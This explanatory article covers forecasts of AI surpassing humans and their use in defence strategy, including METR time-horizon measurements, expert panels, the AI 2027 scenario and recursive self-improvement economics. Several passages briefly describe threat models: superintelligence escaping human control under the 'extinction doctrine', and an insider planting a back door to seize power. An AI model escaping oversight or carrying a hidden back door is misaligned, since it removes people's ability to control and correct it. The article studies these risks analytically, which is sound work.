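# Forecasts that AI will exceed human intelligence and their use in national security strategy

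## What is being forecast, and why does it matter to defence planners?

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed human intelligence are estimates of when machines will match and then surpass people at mental work such as research, engineering and planning. AI researchers, company executives and government advisers make these forecasts, and the predicted dates range from next year to many decades away. Some strategists, especially in the United States, treat these dates as a basis for national security policy. They worry that the first state to own such machines could gain lasting dominance over all others, and that a government that waits for proof will act too late.

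In November 2024 this worry led the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on the security side of trade with China, to make a formal proposal. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favour. Defence planners have to take a view on such claims even if they doubt them, because weapons programmes, alliances and chip factories take years to put in place, and many of the forecast dates fall within those years.

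### What the words mean, and how they move the dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The Commission's definition of AGI combines two targets, and a programme could reach the first without coming close to the second. The first is systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which is AGI. The second is systems that beat "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

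An intelligence explosion might take a developer quickly from AGI to superintelligence. This is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI, because better systems would do better research, which would yield still better systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that this feedback could come through hardware as well as software, since AI might also improve the design of chips and the factories that make them. The feedback might instead be slow, in which case superintelligence would arrive gradually after AGI and states would have time to adjust.

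Because people use these words differently, their dates are hard to compare. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In the same year, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in an essay that AGI was already here, because they counted the breadth of what one system can do. Part of that 24-year gap is real disagreement about the machines, so two forecasts by the same person show the effect of definitions more clearly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a single post in which Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any one human "next year" and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029. He had the same evidence for both dates, which differ because they refer to different levels of capability. The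 difference matters to a defence ministry because the first level might mean a cheap and tireless analyst, and the second an adversary that can out-think its whole staff.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His abstract opens with the claim that human survival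 depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the idea at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extrapolated largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He mentioned the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave a range of years so that nobody could accuse him of continually postponing the date.

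Vinge also made an early version of the race argument. He wrote that the economic and military advantage of each step in automation is so compelling that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. But he did not think the winner would benefit, because a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His short paper therefore contains both the claim that states would lose too much by stopping and the claim that nobody will stay in charge, decades before these became the positions of rival schools of strategy.

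Good and Vinge wrote mostly about humanity and its machines. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which project would reach superintelligence first and how far behind the next one would be. The leader could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Whether it does depends, on his account, on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. A head start of a few months is enough if the transition takes weeks, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, steal or catch up. Bostrom's framing made the forecast a question about the relative power of states, which strategists already had the vocabulary to discuss.

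### Some ideas from the study of war

Scholars of international relations usually start from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own safety. Five of their concepts come up often in arguments about AI.

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. States tend to arm or seek allies against any state that threatens to outgrow the rest, and analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. AI makes the balance harder to assess because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles.

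A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond. This can happen even when no state wants a conflict. For example, a government that builds a huge computing centre for defence has no good way to prove to its neighbours that it will never use it for attack.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. This depends on what the adversary believes, so the threat has to be visible and credible.

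Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States secure it by hiding some of their missiles, typically in submarines or on mobile launchers. As long as two rivals have it, neither can expect to gain by striking first, so any technology that might find those submarines alarms people.

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects a rival to be stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which is made because the rival seems about to strike. A forecast that a rival will grow stronger can therefore motivate a preventive attack before the rival has done anything hostile.

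### From a date to a policy

The argument that connects the forecasts to strategy runs roughly like this:

1. AI will surpass humans by some date, and the date is close enough to plan for.
2. A small lead will grow, because whoever has the best AI researchers, in the form of software, also improves fastest.
3. The lead will become power, through new weapons, cyberattacks, missile defences or sheer industrial output.
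4. Rivals will see this coming and react, whether by racing, spying, sabotage or force.
5. So the state must act now.

Few writers have made the whole argument as plainly as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, and expects older militaries, including their nuclear deterrents, to be hopelessly outclassed within years. He thinks losing rivals might try military sabotage as a last resort. He proposes that the United States get so clearly ahead that China and others accept a non-proliferation regime in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

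The argument for acting now on something that may happen depends on a further assumption, which Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the Manhattan Project proposal to his colleagues, stated in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China has pulled ahead. On this view, the lack of evidence is no reason to wait. This is a respectable position in defence planning, where warning often comes late. It is also hard to argue against, because the absence of a warning from the intelligence agencies no longer counts as reassurance.

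The first three steps of the argument are claims about the world, and each depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if a planner gives 80% to early arrival, 80% to a growing lead if AI does arrive early, and 80% to dominance if the lead does grow, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With 50% at each step, it falls to 12.5%. Advocates can fairly reply that a one-in-eight chance of permanent subordination would still justify a great deal of spending. But the same reasoning applies to other disasters with uncertain odds, including one in which the builders lose control of the AI. When Axios raised that risk, Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer leaves open whether anyone can control the AI.

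The step about rivals, unlike the others, does not depend on the forecast being true. If Beijing believes that Washington is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or the other way round, the frightened side may race or strike even if the technology would have fallen short of expectations. Planners who think the forecasts are nonsense therefore still have to consider who believes them.

### Dominance, extinction or replacement

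Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines", according to what experts expect advanced AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work and speeds up science and growth, while separate states and a recognisable economy survive. The table below sets the three doctrines against the chain. Its last two rows are partly inference, because Amadori and colleagues describe beliefs about AI more than the policies that follow from them.

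| Step in the chain | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses humans soon | Yes | Yes | Mostly no, with prominent exceptions |
| A small lead grows | Yes | Progress runs away, but no state keeps the lead | No |
| The lead becomes power | Yes, for whoever owns the AI | Yes, for the AI itself | Not enough for one state to prevail |
| Rivals react | Yes | Yes, and competition wears down human oversight | As they do to other valuable technologies |
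| The state must act now | Yes, to win | Yes, to slow or stop development | No emergency, though adopting AI well still pays |

The dominance and extinction camps favour different policies, but both expect superintelligence soon, and both think it would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it unless the control problem is solved. They disagree about whether engineers will solve it in time. Amadori and colleagues also point out a weakness in the dominance view. Within the winning state, a small group that controlled a superintelligence, or an engineer who had planted a back door in it, could use it to seize power from the government that entered the race.

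The replacement doctrine is the loosest of the three. It includes the views of Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks AGI is many decades away, and some writings by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, who expect it within a few years.

Amodei appears under all three headings. Amadori and colleagues quote his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for the dominance hope that democracies might turn superior AI into a "durable advantage", and later cite it as an example of the replacement view. They also list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. These positions are compatible, since a person can hope for one outcome and fear another. But the scheme is better suited to classifying statements than people, so an official who asks which camp an adviser belongs to may get no useful answer. The official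 would probably learn more by asking which steps of the chain the adviser accepts, and with what confidence.

The three-way scheme does not work well for someone who expects superhuman AI early but thinks several states will have it at about the same time, with none dominant. It puts this person in the replacement camp with Ng, although the two would give a defence ministry very different advice about the next five years. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence.

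## How are the forecasts made, and how well have they done?

The argument for acting now starts from the claim that AI will surpass humans by a date close enough to plan for. Planners can check that claim against five kinds of forecast: surveys, panels, predictions entered on public websites, extrapolated trends and written scenarios. The forecast dates differ by decades, and a good part of the difference comes from the methods.

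### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys. It writes to people who have recently published at the main AI conferences and asks each for a few points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of some milestone. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and read off the year at which the average reaches 50%. For nearly all tasks, this method gave 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

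Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI overtook humans at most tasks.

The main weakness is that the answers depend heavily on wording. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. A ministry could quote either date just as honestly. The respondents know how to build AI, but most have no practice in forecasting.

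### Panels of experts and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to fix this by putting the same questions to subject experts and to "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other topics. Its first large effort was a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks, moving through four stages of deliberation (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). FRI now runs a three-year panel, asking new questions every month and sometimes repeating old ones to see who has changed their mind.

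Under the panel's strict definition, an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In the April and May 2026 survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

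People tend to quote the panel's 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 falls to roughly 40%, and the 25% chance by 2039 falls to roughly 20%. The definition of AGI is also strict, so a system that could run cyber operations and do most AI research, but was a mediocre lawyer, would not count. A planner can therefore accept the panel's dates and still expect serious trouble well before them.

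FRI also asks panellists to predict what the panel will agree on, because no accepted test for AGI exists. Such questions are easy to misread, and FRI revised the report presented in its *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it had handled one. The panel's bigger weakness is its record on near-term AI progress, discussed below.

### Open forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can register, enter a probability distribution for a question and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores forecasters once the answer is known. On 26 July 2026, the site listed community forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

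The four-year gap between these dates comes largely from differences in the questions' detailed criteria. The first general AI system must pass a long adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), do well on exam and programming questions, and direct a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions. The weaker version doesn't require a robot, but the AI must play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such criteria make it possible to settle the question without an argument, but they can miss what a government cares about. For example, an AI that could design weapons but not build the model car would not meet the criteria for the 2032 forecast.

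The main advantage of a forecasting platform is that its forecasts can change the day news arrives. But its forecasters are self-selected, and many follow the same blogs and podcasts, so they may agree with a prominent scenario only because they have read it.

### Extending a trend

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AGI by 2027 extrapolated the growth of "effective compute", the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. He estimated that it had grown by roughly 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so he expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with 5 as a best guess.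 He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools and work through a problem at length. He reasoned that a second jump as big as the first would take models from the level of a high-school student to roughly that of a capable AI researcher.

The figures for computing power can be checked, but they do not show how much computing power an AI researcher requires. For that, the forecast relies on the school ladder, which is only an analogy. The trend also depends on spending that cannot keep multiplying for long, as Aschenbrenner recognised. His method implies that if AGI has not arrived by around the end of the decade, it could take much longer.

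METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, replaced the school ladder with something it could measure. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the number:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
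2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each AI model on each task six times. (The original study used about eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.)
4. It fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success as a function of the logarithm of the task's length.
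5. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the 50% time horizon, and likewise for 80%.

The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons against the models' release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. METR also tried straight-line and hyperbolic fits, but the exponential fitted much better. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out because it looks just like an exponential until growth starts to slow. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown so far.

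The time horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a 50% success rate averaged across two-hour tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

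### How long until a working month?

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will be able to do a task that takes a skilled person a working month, about 167 hours. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. To reach 167 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/h) times, where h is the starting horizon in hours.

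| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours (50% success) | 3.38 | about 14 months | about 24 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.75 | about 23 months | about 40 months |

Counting from May 2026, the date falls between the summer of 2027 and the autumn of 2029, for one model on one set of tasks. Seven months is the long-run doubling time. Four months is close to the figure used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Nobody can tell yet whether the faster pace will last. The planner also has to decide whether success half the time is good enough, and that choice alone moves the date by about nine months at the faster pace.

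The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warned on its chart on 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks the model can do and longer ones it cannot, and METR has few left that the strongest models cannot do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take humans. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

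A working month was about five doublings away if the true figure was 5 hours, and a little more than one if it was 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty in this one measurement could move the forecast date by about 15 months.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell (METR, 2026). This made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

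### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In its month-by-month account, a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027, then its AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year, while China steals one of its models and races to catch up. *AI 2027* supports this account with separate forecasts of computing power, coding ability and security, and draws heavily on METR's time horizons.

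Writing a scenario forces forecasters to make their assumptions consistent, and it produces predictions specific enough for others to check. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, even though it tends to make the scenario seem more plausible to readers. Many readers also took the 2027 in the title as the authors' central forecast, when most of the authors expected the key events somewhat later.

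Since then the group has regularly published updates from a mathematical model, mostly about two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is one that it would rather keep than the world's best human research team.

The model requires an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which the forecasters set by judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". They do not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters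 disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and also look at AI companies' revenue.

### The record so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but forecasters have also made predictions about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and many of those can now be checked.

Expert panels have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. But something similar happened in 2026, when FRI asked its panellists to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year.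 The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Mythos Preview's result, published on 8 May before the survey closed, was already 3.1 hours.

People who work on AI measurement full-time have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours at the low end of her range. She had already raised her forecast above the long-run trend in case progress was speeding up. Within two months METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra warned readers not to take that figure literally, but she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

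*AI 2027* forecast faster progress than occurred for most of 2025. In August, the forum user tdko compared GPT-5 with the scenario's curves in *tdko's shortform*. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75%, while the scenario forecast 85% by the end of the month. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the steepest of the AI Futures Project's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in early 2026 and concluded that, on the predictions it could quantify, progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Much of the gap in time horizon then closed quickly. By the spring, Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was within an hour of the four-hour mark, though METR tested it on a newer set of tasks.

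The forecasters revised their dates as evidence came in. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates later over 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Others who had taken very fast progress seriously also came to see it as less likely in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by that August, but that actual progress was only about 50% faster than the historical pace. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

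The forecasts changed most in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project uses. Three months earlier, the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

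In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their extrapolation methods give dates for the AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's reports about itself, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the forecasts than it seems.

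Discussion of these forecasts now relies heavily on one report, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the report's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost none, to 2.9, depending on how one handles the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

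Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how far to revise their forecasts. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the updates go in the right direction but still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the usual view in this group is that extreme risks will arrive within a few years, and that a forecast of a few months is an outlier.

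Forecasting panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks, while the most famous scenario predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. Its authors have moved their dates by a year or more in each direction within two years, so a government that changed its plans with each update would already have reversed itself at least once.

### Marcus, Witkin and Naam

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the trend lines measure the wrong thing. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2025 that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, because models fail at some tasks that take people seconds and succeed at others that take hours. He also objected to using a 50% success rate as the threshold, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. His criticism draws on his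 older argument that language models generalise unreliably to situations unlike their training data, so a trend on familiar kinds of task may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

METR concedes much of this. It calls AI abilities "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In response to objections to the 50% bar, it says the 80% horizon, though much shorter, grows at a very similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and reports similar exponential growth from different starting levels. This weakens the claim that the trend is limited to software. It does less to address the worry about unfamiliar situations, because benchmarks in any field contain only things somebody thought to test.

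In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone. Besides the artificial tasks, he objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people from its own network. If they were slower than is typical in their field, every time horizon is too long. But if they were slow by the same factor on every task, the whole curve would shift without changing the doubling time. The objection therefore weakens claims about what AI can do today more than claims about how fast it is improving.

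The technologist Ramez Naam has better evidence than any earlier critic, because AI companies have begun to publish how their own staff use AI. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous correction for vague or impossible requests. For the same kind of work, estimates based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 to 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* curve gives lengths over 100 times longer.

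Some of this gap is to be expected, because METR compares AI to a new hire with no background on the project. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a much shorter task when the expert does it. If the gap stays constant and growth is exponential, Naam's figures delay the date by some years but don't rule it out. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes about 9.3 doublings. Starting from October 2026, that takes about 37 months at four months per doubling, which means late 2029. At seven months per doubling, it means early 2032.

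Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. If that continues, the doubling times in the calculation above are too short for real work, and the forecast dates move much later. But the data cover only four months at one company, and staff tend to hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which could hold the success rate down. Another year of the same data, with some check on how hard the tasks are, would do much to settle whether growth is slower than forecast. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable data, as do some of the forecasters he criticises.

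### What task length leaves out for a defence planner

METR lists several ways in which its tasks differ from real work, and some of them are serious for a defence planner. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, as partners or opponents, although METR thinks either would probably make a task harder. Most military tasks have an opponent trying to make them fail. Mistakes have serious consequences in very few of METR's tasks, so an agent can usually break something, notice and try again. An operator who sets off an alarm inside an enemy network may not get a second attempt. Few of the tasks require the agent to ration anything scarce, such as fuel, interceptors or satellite time.

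Reliability is a bigger problem than the 80% figure suggests. An operation with ten steps in a row, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works about 11% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Fitting the curve given earlier to Mythos Preview's two figures, 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, and extending it to 99% gives a horizon of roughly four minutes. That estimate is too far beyond anything METR has measured to use for planning, but it does show that a 16-hour horizon at 50% is a poor guide to work that has to go right nearly every time.

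Task length also leaves out cost, which a ministry would need to know when deciding whether to run a million AI analysts. METR has started measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI gives more improvement per dollar than a human does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Human experts needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. The AI models had horizons from $0 to $3,300, so beyond a fairly small budget humans gave more improvement per dollar. Newer models may do better, and METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain.

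Finally, METR's chart covers only some public models. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and METR saw them because Anthropic gave it access. A government that wants to know how far ahead a rival is has to learn about systems that the rival has no reason to show anyone, and that even their makers may not have measured well.

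## Would a small lead in AI grow into a decisive one?

Suppose a government knew its AI was four months ahead. In most industries that is a small advantage, because followers can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes. AI might be different, because a company whose AI can do research can add researchers by running more copies of its best model. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) forecasts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American lab will start growing from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

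The leader would get this workforce four months before its rival and would spend those months using it to build something better. Believers in dominance conclude that the gap can only grow from then on. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

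### When does the feedback speed up?

Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, express the balance between these effects as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that efficiency doubles r times with each doubling of cumulative research effort, and that the first doubling of effort takes 12 months. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the work goes 2^r times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

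| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. (The table simplifies by holding the speed of work constant within each step.)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that r is about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have each grown roughly threefold a year. The estimate is rough because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff and chips.

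If AI did all the research, an r above 1 would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. But people still do much of the research, so doubling software efficiency far less than doubles total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more numbers, one for how much efficiency raises capability and one for how much capability raises research effort. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above 1.

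Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. By their figures, the product reaches 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

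With a product of 0.56, each gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56 times as large, so the total is 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …, or about 2.3 times the original gain. In this simple model, AI could more than double the pace of progress without starting a runaway, provided companies keep adding people and chips as fast as before.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If engineers were only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive by the end, each of the second eight points raised productivity by about 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

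### What the companies report, and what outsiders find

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short snippets of code out of chatbots in 2023, and agents writing whole files by 2025. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' figures. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising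 from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

Most of these numbers measure activity, such as code and spending, which can grow much faster than discoveries. Anthropic's own estimate of its overall speedup is far lower than eightfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report describes its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

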